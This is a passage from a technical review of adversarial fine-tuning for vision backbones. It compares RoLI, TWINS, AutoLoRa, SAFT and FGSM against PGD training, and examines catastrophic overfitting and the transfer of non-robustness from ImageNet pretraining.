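LoRA adds a correction BA to each weight matrix, and Hua and colleagues say that in the third step they set both A and B to zero. This would stop LoRA from learning, because each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor. But their LoRA model beat the linear probe by 21 points on CIFAR-10, so their code presumably leaves one matrix non-zero, as the original LoRA does. They don't apply RoLI to visual prompts, because even a prompt of zeros takes up some of the network's attention and changes its output.

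The results below are percentages for full fine-tuning of Swin-B. CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds. The PGD budget is 8/255 for all datasets. The AutoAttack (AA) budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the other three.

| Target | Clean, random head | Clean, RoLI | PGD, random head | PGD, RoLI | AA, random head | AA, RoLI | AA, linear probe only |
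|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 | 94.18 | 59.12 | 60.85 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 | 76.25 | 35.62 | 37.38 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 18.4 |
| Caltech256 | 77.35 | 83.78 | 49.13 | 55.42 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 65.7 |
| CUB200 | 70.83 | 74.28 | 31.55 | 32.03 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 | 91.55 | 24.79 | 45.57 | 42.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Average | 76.28 | 84.01 | 40.04 | 46.25 | 48.3 | 57.0 | 44.9 |

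RoLI improved every result for full fine-tuning, and raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 48.3% to 57.0%. Hua and colleagues also applied it to adapters, LoRA and bias tuning. On average across all four methods, it raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and PGD accuracy by 2.44. The caption of their results table swaps these two numbers, but they are correct in the introduction and match the table's averages.

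Much of RoLI's benefit may not require adversarial training of the head. When Hua and colleagues trained the head on clean images instead, full fine-tuning on Caltech256 reached 52.85% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.13% from a random head and 55.42% with RoLI. The clean-trained head therefore gave about 60% of RoLI's gain over a random head on Caltech256, but only 0.2 of the 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

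The learning rate probably also contributes. The best rate for full fine-tuning was 0.0005 with a random head, but 0.0001 with RoLI, or 0.00005 on Stanford Dogs. A low rate protects the backbone, but a random head needs a higher one to learn the new classes in the time available. Giving the head a higher rate than the backbone might have some of the same effect in a single run, and would be a useful baseline.

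### The Stanford Dogs result

Most of RoLI's average gain under AutoAttack comes from Stanford Dogs. With full fine-tuning, RoLI gained 31.0 points on Stanford Dogs and an average of 3.1 on the other four datasets. Without Stanford Dogs, RoLI changed average AutoAttack accuracy by +1.2 points for LoRA, −0.1 for adapters and −0.6 for bias tuning. So a trained head mainly helps when fine-tuning can change the whole backbone, which is also when a random head can do the most harm.

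On Stanford Dogs, the second stage of RoLI, full fine-tuning from the trained head, barely improved on the linear probe. Clean accuracy stayed at 91.55%, and AutoAttack accuracy was unchanged at both budgets. PGD accuracy rose by 0.12 points, or about ten of the 8,580 test images. The 31 points therefore measure the damage that full fine-tuning does when it starts from a random head, which linear probing alone would have avoided.

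Stanford Dogs is also an unusually easy target for a network pretrained on ImageNet, because Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues downloaded its images from ImageNet (*Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) describes the dataset as a subset of the training data for the ImageNet competition, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet that researchers normally use for pretraining. Its experiments on Stanford Dogs therefore used a network pretrained without any dog images.

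Hua and colleagues did not take this precaution. Their robust backbone had already trained on attacked versions of the pictures in the Stanford Dogs test set, with ImageNet's breed labels, so a new head only had to recover distinctions the backbone had already learned on those pictures. The linear probe's high robust accuracy therefore partly reflects robustness on familiar images, and is weak evidence of how well robust features transfer to new ones. The same overlap makes linear probing look better than it is in any comparison that uses this dataset and an ImageNet backbone.

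Zhao and Bagchi later ran RoLI on Stanford Dogs with a robust Swin-B from the same collection of weights. They trained and tested at the same budget, using ten-step PGD for the tests.

| Adversarial fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full, random head | 39.28 | 24.48 |
| Full, RoLI | 64.64 | 36.56 |
| Linear probing | 68.96 | 34.15 |
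| Bias tuning, random head | 66.93 | 37.18 |
| Adapters, random head | 67.28 | 36.77 |

RoLI again made full fine-tuning work. But at 4/255 the combination was 4.3 points worse than stopping after the linear probe, and at 8/255 it was no better than bias tuning from a random head. It also took 749 minutes, about twice as long as an average single run, because it runs the attacks twice.

Zhao and Bagchi's results also cast doubt on linear probing's lead on Caltech256. At 8/255, their linear probe reached 53.43%, close to Hua and colleagues' 54.47%, but their adapters reached 57.78% and their bias tuning 57.42%. Both beat the 55.42% that Hua and colleagues got from RoLI with full fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi report the best test score from any epoch, whereas Hua and colleagues chose the epoch on separate validation images. This slightly inflates all of Zhao and Bagchi's scores but is unlikely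 to explain why the methods rank differently. Parameter-efficient methods seem more sensitive to training settings than either set of results suggests on its own.

### Pretraining at 4/255 and testing at 8/255

The robust backbones were trained against attacks of 4/255, but Hua and colleagues fine-tuned them at 8/255. Their AutoAttack results on Stanford Dogs show how much this mismatch matters when the backbone stays frozen.

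| Fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full, random head | 42.5 | 20.1 |
| Adapters, random head | 68.5 | 36.3 |
| Linear probing | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Full, RoLI | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| LoRA, RoLI | 74.3 | 38.4 |

The linear probe was 5.0 points ahead of adapters at 4/255 but 5.4 points behind at 8/255. Source training had penalised attacks only up to 4/255, so it hadn't encouraged the features to stay stable under larger ones. A linear probe trains only a new head, which can rely more on the features that do stay stable but can't make the others more stable. Adapters and LoRA change the features themselves, so training on the target at 8/255 can extend the features' robustness to that budget.

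The choice of test budget also affects RoLI's main result. Hua and colleagues used 4/255 for the high-resolution datasets, partly to match the pretraining. If the average used the 8/255 result for Stanford Dogs, the gain for full fine-tuning would fall from 8.7 points to about 4.7. Testing at 4/255 is reasonable, but it favours methods that leave the backbone mostly unchanged. A developer who needs robustness at 8/255 should look for a backbone pretrained at that budget or choose a fine-tuning method that can change the features.

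### TWINS and its two sets of batch statistics

Another approach is to protect the inherited features throughout adversarial fine-tuning, however the head is initialised. Shafahi and colleagues had done this for clean training by penalising changes in the features. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same penalty during adversarial fine-tuning of a robust ResNet-50, and also tested training on some of the source images alongside the target images. On CIFAR-10, neither method improved clean or robust accuracy. On Caltech256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that these constraints restrict the network too much, which is plausible because adversarial training already discourages fragile features.

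Their own method, TWINS, preserves only the statistics in the batch normalisation layers. These layers normally standardise each feature using its mean and standard deviation σ in the current batch, and they store running averages for use after training. TWINS keeps two versions of the network that share all their weights but normalise differently. The Frozen Net uses the means and standard deviations from robust pretraining, and the Adaptive Net uses those of the target images. One training step works as follows.

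1. Attack a batch of target images, using the Adaptive Net to compute the gradients.
2. Send half of the attacked images through the Adaptive Net and the other half through the Frozen Net.
3. Add the two losses, with a weight λ on the Frozen Net's, and update the shared weights.

After training, the developer keeps only the Adaptive Net. Splitting the batch means that training takes hardly any longer than usual.

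The Frozen Net keeps information from the source because the shared weights must work with the stored statistics as well as the new ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

TWINS also changes the gradients. In an ordinary batch normalisation layer, doubling a weight vector w doubles the feature and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same and the gradient halves:

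‖∇w‖ = ‖∇u‖ / ‖w‖, where u = w / ‖w‖

Training can therefore enlarge the gradients just by shrinking the weights, but this also makes the gradients noisier. In the Frozen Net σ is fixed, so shrinking the weights does not have this effect. Liu and colleagues measured larger gradients with TWINS but no clear increase in their relative noise. They also found that TWINS reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell by 0.83 points from the best epoch to the last, compared with 2.43 points for ordinary adversarial training.

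TWINS moved away from its initial weights faster than ordinary adversarial training did, which is odd for a method meant to preserve what the source training learned. This faster movement suggests that some of the benefit comes from better optimisation. Even with the uninformative statistics, TWINS beat ordinary adversarial training on some measures.

TWINS improves modestly on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Across five datasets at 8/255, it raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and average AutoAttack accuracy by 1.21. The AutoAttack gain was 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell slightly on Caltech256 and CUB200. With the TRADES loss, the average gain was 0.69 points.

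The choice of initial weights mattered more than this. Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from three starting points with ordinary adversarial training.

| Start | Caltech256, clean / PGD (%) | CUB200, clean / PGD (%) | Stanford Dogs, clean / PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
| Ordinary pretrained | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
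| Robust | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

Compared with the ordinary pretrained start, the robust start raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points. The share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack hardly changed. It was 62% from the ordinary start and 64% from the robust one on Caltech256, and 32% and 33% on Stanford Dogs. In these experiments, a robust start mostly helped the network learn the target classes under adversarial training, and robust accuracy rose along with clean accuracy.

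### AutoLoRa and a separate branch for the clean loss

TRADES trains the same backbone to classify clean images correctly and to keep its predictions stable under attack. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) measured the gradients of these two objectives during fine-tuning and found that they pointed in very different directions. With TWINS, the directions were closer and robust accuracy was higher. Xu and colleagues concluded that the conflict between the gradients was harming robustness, though two methods are too few to establish this.

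AutoLoRa gives each objective its own path. Attacked images x′ pass through the backbone θ, while clean images x pass through a copy with a low-rank correction, θ + BA. The clean loss can update A and B but not θ. Writing f for the network without the correction and f_BA for the network with it, the loss is

λ₁ · CE( f_BA(x), y ) + (1 − λ₁) · CE( f(x′), y ) + λ₂ · KL( f(x′), f_BA(x) )

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss and KL is the divergence that TRADES uses. The first term trains the branch to classify clean images, and the second trains the backbone to classify attacked images. The third pulls the backbone's predictions on attacked images towards the branch's predictions on clean ones. The head still receives gradients from both objectives, so the separation applies only to the backbone.

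Xu and colleagues use LoRA differently from Hua and colleagues. Xu's team keeps the whole backbone trainable, adds a LoRA branch with less than 5% as many parameters, and discards the branch after training.

AutoLoRa also sets its loss weights from the branch's accuracy a on clean training images, with λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a. At first a is low, so training concentrates on the clean loss. When a reaches 0.8, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 4.8, so training concentrates on attacked images. Because the branch initially learns most of the clean task, this schedule may also keep some of the random head's early gradients from reaching the backbone.

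AutoLoRa was more accurate than TWINS under AutoAttack at 8/255 on all six target datasets, by an average of 1.2 points with both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The largest gain was 3.0 points, on Stanford Dogs. With ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was about 0.7 points lower than that of TWINS. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but they chose each method's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, so the absolute scores are slightly too high.

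They also varied the pretraining budget, including zero, which means starting from an ordinary pretrained model. The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The texture dataset, DTD-57, has only 2,760 training images.

| Target | Fine-tuning | Ordinary start | Robust start, 4/255 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES-style | 13.33 | 30.08 | 16.75 |
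| CIFAR-100 | TWINS | 26.24 | 30.37 | 4.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoLoRa | 27.21 | 32.71 | 5.50 |
| DTD-57 | TRADES-style | 7.23 | 23.49 | 16.26 |
| DTD-57 | TWINS | 8.72 | 24.87 | 16.15 |
| DTD-57 | AutoLoRa | 9.63 | 27.34 | 17.71 |

On CIFAR-100, better fine-tuning removed most of the disadvantage of starting from an ordinary backbone. The TRADES-style runs used settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for robust backbones, which may explain why they did so badly with an ordinary one. On DTD-57, no method closed the gap between ordinary and robust backbones. A network can learn robust features during target training on CIFAR-100's 50,000 images, but with DTD-57's 2,760 it depends much more on already having them.

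Raising the pretraining budget from 4/255 to 8/255 added between 0.6 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, depending on the method. So the mismatch in budgets matters much less when the whole backbone is updated than it did for linear probing.

Hua and colleagues use TWINS and AutoLoRa as baselines for RoLI, with average PGD accuracies of 36.41% and 39.32% on their five datasets. RoLI with full fine-tuning reached 46.25%. But the baseline figures come from the original papers and used a ResNet-50, while RoLI used Swin-B, which is larger and newer. Full fine-tuning of Swin-B from a random head already reached 40.04%, so changing the backbone is enough to overtake both methods. TWINS can't run on Swin-B unchanged, because Swin-B has no batch normalisation layers, but AutoLoRa's branch could in principle attach to it. Without tests on the same backbone, it is unclear whether RoLI is better than either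 method, or whether combining them would help.

### Choosing individual weights

A more recent method selects single weights instead of whole layers or added modules. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from ordinary ImageNet weights and run one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients. For each weight θᵢ they compute

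sᵢ = E[ |∂L(θ, x + δ, y) / ∂θᵢ| ]

where δ is the PGD perturbation. Their method, SAFT, then adversarially trains the 5% of weights with the highest scores and keeps the rest at their pretrained values. It searches only the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers, so it updates 3.6% of ViT-B. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Model and target | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | SAFT (%) |
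|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 41.16 | 38.63 | 41.61 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 35.92 | 29.85 | 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 22.58 | 19.76 | 21.80 |
| ViT-B, Tiny ImageNet | 14.92 | 4.89 | 14.34 |

SAFT came close to full fine-tuning while training far fewer weights, so the number of weights updated can't be the only reason parameter-efficient methods do poorly from an ordinary start. Which weights are updated also matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained a random 5% of ViT-B's weights on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 11.92%. It was 25.36% when they chose weights by their gradients on clean images, and 44.41% with SAFT.

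Wang and colleagues infer that robustness depends on a specific small set of weights, but the evidence is mixed. Models trained with the two alternative selections also had clean accuracies of only 52% and 54%, compared with 83% for SAFT, so they struggled to learn the task at all. The set of high-gradient weights also changed, and by the tenth epoch only 56% of it matched the original selection.

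SAFT saves memory but not time, because each step still computes the full gradient and the attack. Training ViT-B for 40 epochs takes about 4.8 hours with either SAFT or full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues didn't try SAFT from robust weights, where it would have less to gain. Hua and colleagues' visual prompts, trained from robust weights, were within two points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and ahead of it on Caltech256.

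## PGD or FGSM for the target's adversarial training

Updating fewer weights saves little time in adversarial fine-tuning, but replacing seven-step PGD with FGSM reduces the computation needed for the attack. Catastrophic overfitting often ruins FGSM training from random weights. Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM avoids this problem at the usual budgets when training starts from a robust backbone.

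### What the attack costs

A pass is one forward and one backward run through the network to compute gradients. PGD-7 needs seven passes to make the attacked images and an eighth to update the weights. FGSM needs one pass for each, so it should take 2/8, or 25%, as long as PGD-7. Zhao and Bagchi measured an average of 24.6% when they trained Swin-B on Caltech256 for 40 epochs.

| Weights updated | PGD-7 (hours) | FGSM (hours) | FGSM time as a share of PGD-7 (%) |
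|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.5 | 3.9 | 28.6 |
| Adapters | 13.3 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
| Biases | 13.0 | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| Head only | 12.0 | 2.3 | 19.4 |

The close match is partly luck, because passes don't all take the same time. Let a be the total time for one attack pass per batch over the whole run, and u the total time for the weight updates. For full fine-tuning, 7a + u = 810 minutes and a + u = 231 minutes, so a is about 96 minutes and u about 135. For linear probing, a is again about 96 minutes but u only 43. These values of u almost exactly match the clean training times of 136 and 43 minutes.

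FGSM speeds up linear probing by a factor of 5.1 but full fine-tuning by only 3.5, because freezing the backbone reduces computation only for the update.

### How FGSM training collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the image's budget. If the loss is linear within the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the best possible attack. If the alignment is near 0, the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

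1. Alignment started high, at 0.85, and FGSM worked nearly as well as PGD. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, and robust accuracy under PGD climbed to about 40%.
2. Around epoch 23, the loss became sharply curved around each image. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.
3. FGSM steps no longer led to damaging changes, so accuracy on FGSM images jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.
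4. PGD still found damaging changes, and accuracy under it fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

After that, the network classifies the training images easily, so further training does little to help it recover. A developer who monitored only FGSM accuracy would think the model had suddenly improved.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, investigated why the loss becomes so curved. They added a fixed pattern for each class to the CIFAR-10 images and varied its strength. The network ignored very weak patterns, and it could classify images from very strong ones alone because no permitted attack could hide them. But when the strength was close to ε, FGSM training collapsed at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where it had been stable on the original images.

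A pattern of that strength is easy to learn but not robust by itself, so a robust network has to combine it with harder features from the original image. Curvature rose under both training attacks as the networks learned to combine them. PGD training then limited the curvature, while under FGSM training it grew to 100 times the PGD level. When the researchers removed the overlap between the patterns and the images, training did not collapse in any of the settings they tried.

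They conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut that lets the network drop the hard robust features and use the easy non-robust ones once FGSM stops working. The evidence from unaltered images is more limited. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at 8/255, giving 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%, but didn't help at 16/255.

### Label leaking

A network can also score well on FGSM images by using the perturbation to predict the label. In a linear model with score w·x and classes y = ±1, FGSM adds −yε · sign(w) to each image, so every image in a class receives the same pattern, which reveals the label. In a deep network the perturbation varies from image to image, but it may still be regular enough for the network to predict the label from it.

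In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that their FGSM-trained ImageNet networks classified FGSM images much more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because these produce less predictable perturbations, and with one-step attacks that didn't use the true label. They therefore recommend computing one-step attacks from the network's predicted class.

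Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting both inflate FGSM accuracy, but a network trained with some label leaking can still resist PGD. Generating the FGSM examples with the predicted class instead of the true label stops the leak but doesn't make the loss any less curved.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made FGSM training work from random weights by moving each image to a random point η within its budget before the step:

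δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, training with plain FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Adding a random start raised this to 44.01% with a step size of α = ε and 46.06% with α = 1.25ε, but accuracy was 0.00% with α = 2ε. PGD-7 training reached 50.69%. Wong and colleagues tried stopping plain FGSM training as soon as PGD accuracy dropped on a small batch of training images. This gave 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%, compared with 85.18% at the end of the full run.

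They thought the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason. Clipping makes the average perturbation smaller, and the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, which gives perturbations of about the same size, reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start. Both runs used early stopping.

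A random start therefore helps only a little. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *SORA* (2026), a small vision transformer trained this way on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, scored 45.85% on clean images, 74.16% under FGSM and 8.22% under PGD. FGSM is probably leaking labels here too, since it raised accuracy by 28 points.

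Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the image and at the random point have the same direction, so it encourages the network to stay in the region where FGSM works. It prevented collapse in their ResNet-18 at budgets as large as 32/255, but the update differentiates through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. The penalty also doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024), a larger network trained on CIFAR-100 collapsed in all ten runs with a random start and in nine of ten with gradient alignment.

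### FGSM from a robust start

Zhao and Bagchi used FGSM without either remedy to fine-tune robust Swin-B and ViT-B backbones on five datasets. The table gives FGSM's accuracy minus PGD-7's, in percentage points, averaged over full fine-tuning, adapters, bias tuning and linear probing. The test attack was ten-step PGD with the same perturbation budget as in training. Flowers102 has only 2,040 training images.

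| Target | Swin-B, 4/255, robust | Swin-B, 4/255, clean | Swin-B, 8/255, robust | Swin-B, 8/255, clean | ViT-B, 8/255, robust | ViT-B, 8/255, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | −0.35 | +0.46 | −1.04 | +1.89 | −1.46 | +0.52 |
| Stanford Dogs | +0.33 | +0.81 | −1.15 | +1.17 | −1.60 | +2.41 |
| Flowers102 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −1.10 | −0.06 | −1.73 | +0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.85 | +0.24 | −2.08 | +1.63 | −2.51 | +1.53 |
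| CIFAR-100 | −0.67 | +0.48 | −1.60 | +1.42 | −1.96 | +1.61 |
| Average | −0.39 | +0.35 | −1.39 | +1.21 | −1.85 | +1.27 |

At 8/255, FGSM gave lower robust accuracy than PGD on every dataset, so the loss is probably real, but it is small and mostly comes with a similar gain in clean accuracy. A slightly weaker training attack would have about the same effect. When Wong and colleagues trained from random weights, even the best random-start FGSM was 4.6 points behind PGD-7.

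AutoAttack gave much the same result. On 1,000 test images each from Stanford Dogs and Flowers102, FGSM's average was within 0.5 points of PGD-7's at both budgets. This check matters because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that, after some collapses on larger images, PGD missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

FGSM also makes RoLI, which trains the head before the rest of the network, much faster. On Stanford Dogs, using FGSM in both stages took 182 minutes, about a quarter of the time needed with PGD in both, and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points at 4/255 and 1.2 at 8/255. Using FGSM for the head and PGD for the second stage gave the highest scores, 65.73% and 37.35%, but took 465 minutes. These scores are about a point higher than with PGD in both stages, a difference that may be due to chance.

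### Where FGSM fine-tuning breaks down

Zhao and Bagchi also raised the budget well above the usual values for Swin-B on Caltech256. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent, with PGD-7 training before the slash and FGSM training after it.

| Budget | All weights | Adapters | Biases | Head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.52 / 63.64 | 74.76 / 74.52 | 73.02 / 72.85 | 71.41 / 71.30 |
| 8/255 | 50.42 / 50.13 | 57.78 / 56.86 | 57.42 / 55.50 | 53.43 / 52.30 |
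| 12/255 | 40.90 / 37.67 | 46.06 / 41.54 | 44.97 / 39.43 | – |
| 16/255 | 34.45 / 24.45 | 37.14 / 26.87 | 35.36 / 24.14 | 31.07 / 27.23 |
| 24/255 | 2.94 / 9.10 | 25.73 / 5.93 | 23.69 / 9.13 | 17.84 / 11.94 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 10.88 / 5.01 |

Catastrophic overfitting began at 12/255 for full fine-tuning, 16/255 for adapters and 24/255 for bias tuning. Linear probing showed none, even at 32/255. Some of this overfitting is not visible in the table, which reports the best epoch of each run. For example, full fine-tuning at 12/255 was overfitting by the end, yet its best epoch was only 3.2 points behind PGD. The epoch-by-epoch curves are better evidence of stability, but Zhao and Bagchi show them only for Caltech256.

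FGSM training can be a poor substitute for PGD even when it is stable. At 16/255, bias tuning with FGSM didn't collapse but ended 11.2 points behind PGD, slightly worse than adapters, which did collapse. FGSM's single large step is a weak attack at such budgets. Zhao and Bagchi found that the angle between FGSM and PGD perturbations on linear probes widened as the budget grew.

At 8/255 on Caltech256, the usual remedies for collapse in FGSM training did not improve robust accuracy. Averaged over the four fine-tuning methods, plain FGSM reached 53.68% in 192 minutes. Adding a random start gave 53.28% in the same time, and adding gradient alignment gave 53.68% in 290 minutes. Plain FGSM did not collapse here, so the random start may only have weakened the training attack slightly, which would explain the 0.4-point drop.

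### Why the 2019 comparison came out differently

In Davchev and colleagues' comparison, transfer with FGSM training on both the source and the target (fgsm→fgsm) was less robust to PGD than FGSM training without transfer. The two studies most likely disagree because their source networks were trained against different attacks. Davchev and colleagues' source network was trained only against FGSM, and its frozen features gave almost no robustness to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi's backbones came from the same collection of PGD-trained networks that Hua and colleagues used.

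The two experiments also differ in architecture, datasets and the share of clean images in each batch. The 2019 comparison didn't include a pgd→fgsm run on the CIFAR networks, which would have isolated the effect of the source attack.

### Is the robust start responsible?

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that parameter-efficient methods stabilise FGSM by limiting how much the features can change, which acts as a regulariser. The order in which the methods broke down fits this idea. For linear probing, the gradient that FGSM uses also shows why it should hold:

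∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (p − y)

Here J(x) describes how the frozen backbone's features respond to each pixel, W is the head, and p − y is the error in the class probabilities. Training can change W but not J, so it can't make the features more curved.

The robust initialisation might explain why full fine-tuning was stable at 8/255. Restricted features can't, because every weight was free to change. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, curvature grows while a network learns to combine robust and non-robust features, and a robust backbone has already learned much of this combination under an attack that keeps curvature low. Measuring curvature during fine-tuning would test this explanation. High gradient alignment at the start can't be enough to prevent collapse, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's randomly initialised network also had it and still collapsed.

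Architecture is a rival explanation. Zhao and Bagchi saw a collapse from random weights on Caltech256 at 8/255, but they used a ResNet-50 because training a transformer from scratch would have taken too much compute. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on ImageNet with random-start FGSM at 2/255. Training was steady for Swin-B but unstable for a large CaiT, which has a different design. In *SORA*, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM scored 25.4% under both FGSM and PGD, but it had learned little, with a clean accuracy of only 38%.

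Whether FGSM training collapses also depends on the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse when they trained on ImageNet from random weights with plain FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255. The robust initialisation may therefore have contributed little to Zhao and Bagchi's stable results at 4/255.

A control experiment that fine-tuned the same transformers with FGSM from ordinary pretrained weights would settle this. *Blacksmith* (Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2023) comes close, fine-tuning a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs with three random seeds. Plain FGSM averaged 9.93% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14.05 points, which is possible only if two runs ended at about zero and the third near 30%. Two-step PGD averaged 43.51%.

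Salmani and colleagues don't name their starting weights, but their PGD-trained model reached 90% clean accuracy, far more than the transformer trained from scratch in *SORA*. The weights were therefore almost certainly pretrained, probably on clean images. Zhao and Bagchi's robust ViT-B, fully fine-tuned with FGSM on the same target and budget, reached 57.09%, only 2.3 points below PGD-7. If the guess about the weights is right, neither pretraining nor the transformer design is enough to prevent collapse, and the robust start probably matters.

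The learning-rate schedules also differed, though, and the schedule alone can determine the outcome. Salmani and colleagues' random-start FGSM averaged 43.23% with one schedule and 0.0% with another, while two-step PGD stayed above 41% with both. Two-step PGD needs three passes per update and took 39% longer than FGSM in their timings, so for a developer without a robust backbone, it is a precaution that adds fairly little training time.

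## Adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary pretrained model

Robust initialisation requires robust pretrained weights, which have not been published for most models. Nearly all widely used backbones in public repositories were trained only on clean images, because adversarial pretraining takes much more computation. A developer who starts from one of these backbones has to add robustness while training on the target task.

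### Vulnerabilities that come with ImageNet weights

Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attack than starting from random weights. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks from both starting points on clean images from seven datasets, including Alphabet, which they made from shifted and noisy letters. They then attacked the networks with a budget of 0.5, evidently on the 0–255 scale, which is a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. Because the networks had no adversarial training, a larger budget would have left little to compare.

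| Target | Clean, random start | Clean, ImageNet start | PGD, random start | PGD, ImageNet start | AutoAttack, random start | AutoAttack, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 | 89.78 | 40.23 | 15.70 | 5.61 | 1.04 |
| NICO | 81.29 | 94.27 | 53.45 | 28.33 | 13.06 | 5.57 |
| Flowers | 61.29 | 91.98 | 55.96 | 27.86 | 3.48 | 11.35 |
| Cars | 74.54 | 81.25 | 53.61 | 18.57 | 3.46 | 2.46 |
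| Food | 74.52 | 78.93 | 28.24 | 22.30 | 2.45 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 | 95.54 | 57.33 | 1.34 | 18.61 | 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.92 | 2.90 | 99.69 | 0.00 |

Under ten-step PGD, pretraining lowered robust accuracy on every dataset. Among the real datasets, the result was starkest on CIFAR-10, where pretraining removed almost all the robustness without improving clean accuracy.

This result is considerably weaker under AutoAttack. On Pets the difference shrinks from 24.5 points to 4.6, and on Flowers it reverses. Gradient masking probably inflated the PGD scores of the randomly initialised networks. The effect is still large on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, but on most of the other datasets both kinds of network have so little robustness that the difference hardly matters.

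Better evidence that the fragility comes from the pretrained network is in Zhang and colleagues' tests with universal perturbations, which are designed to push almost any image towards a chosen class. Perturbations computed on the ImageNet network also fooled the networks fine-tuned from it, but had little effect on networks trained from random weights. On Alphabet, a perturbation computed on the finished fine-tuned network already worked against the same network in its first batches of training, before it could have learned that weakness from the letters. This perturbation looked like noise, whereas the equivalent one for a randomly initialised network showed the edges of the letter.

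They conclude that the fine-tuned networks inherit non-robust features from ImageNet. They also find that networks lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the target dataset's features were further from ImageNet's, although seven datasets are few for establishing such a trend. Their explanation for why the ImageNet network uses these features is more speculative. They hypothesise that a network relies on non-robust features when the source task is too hard for its capacity.

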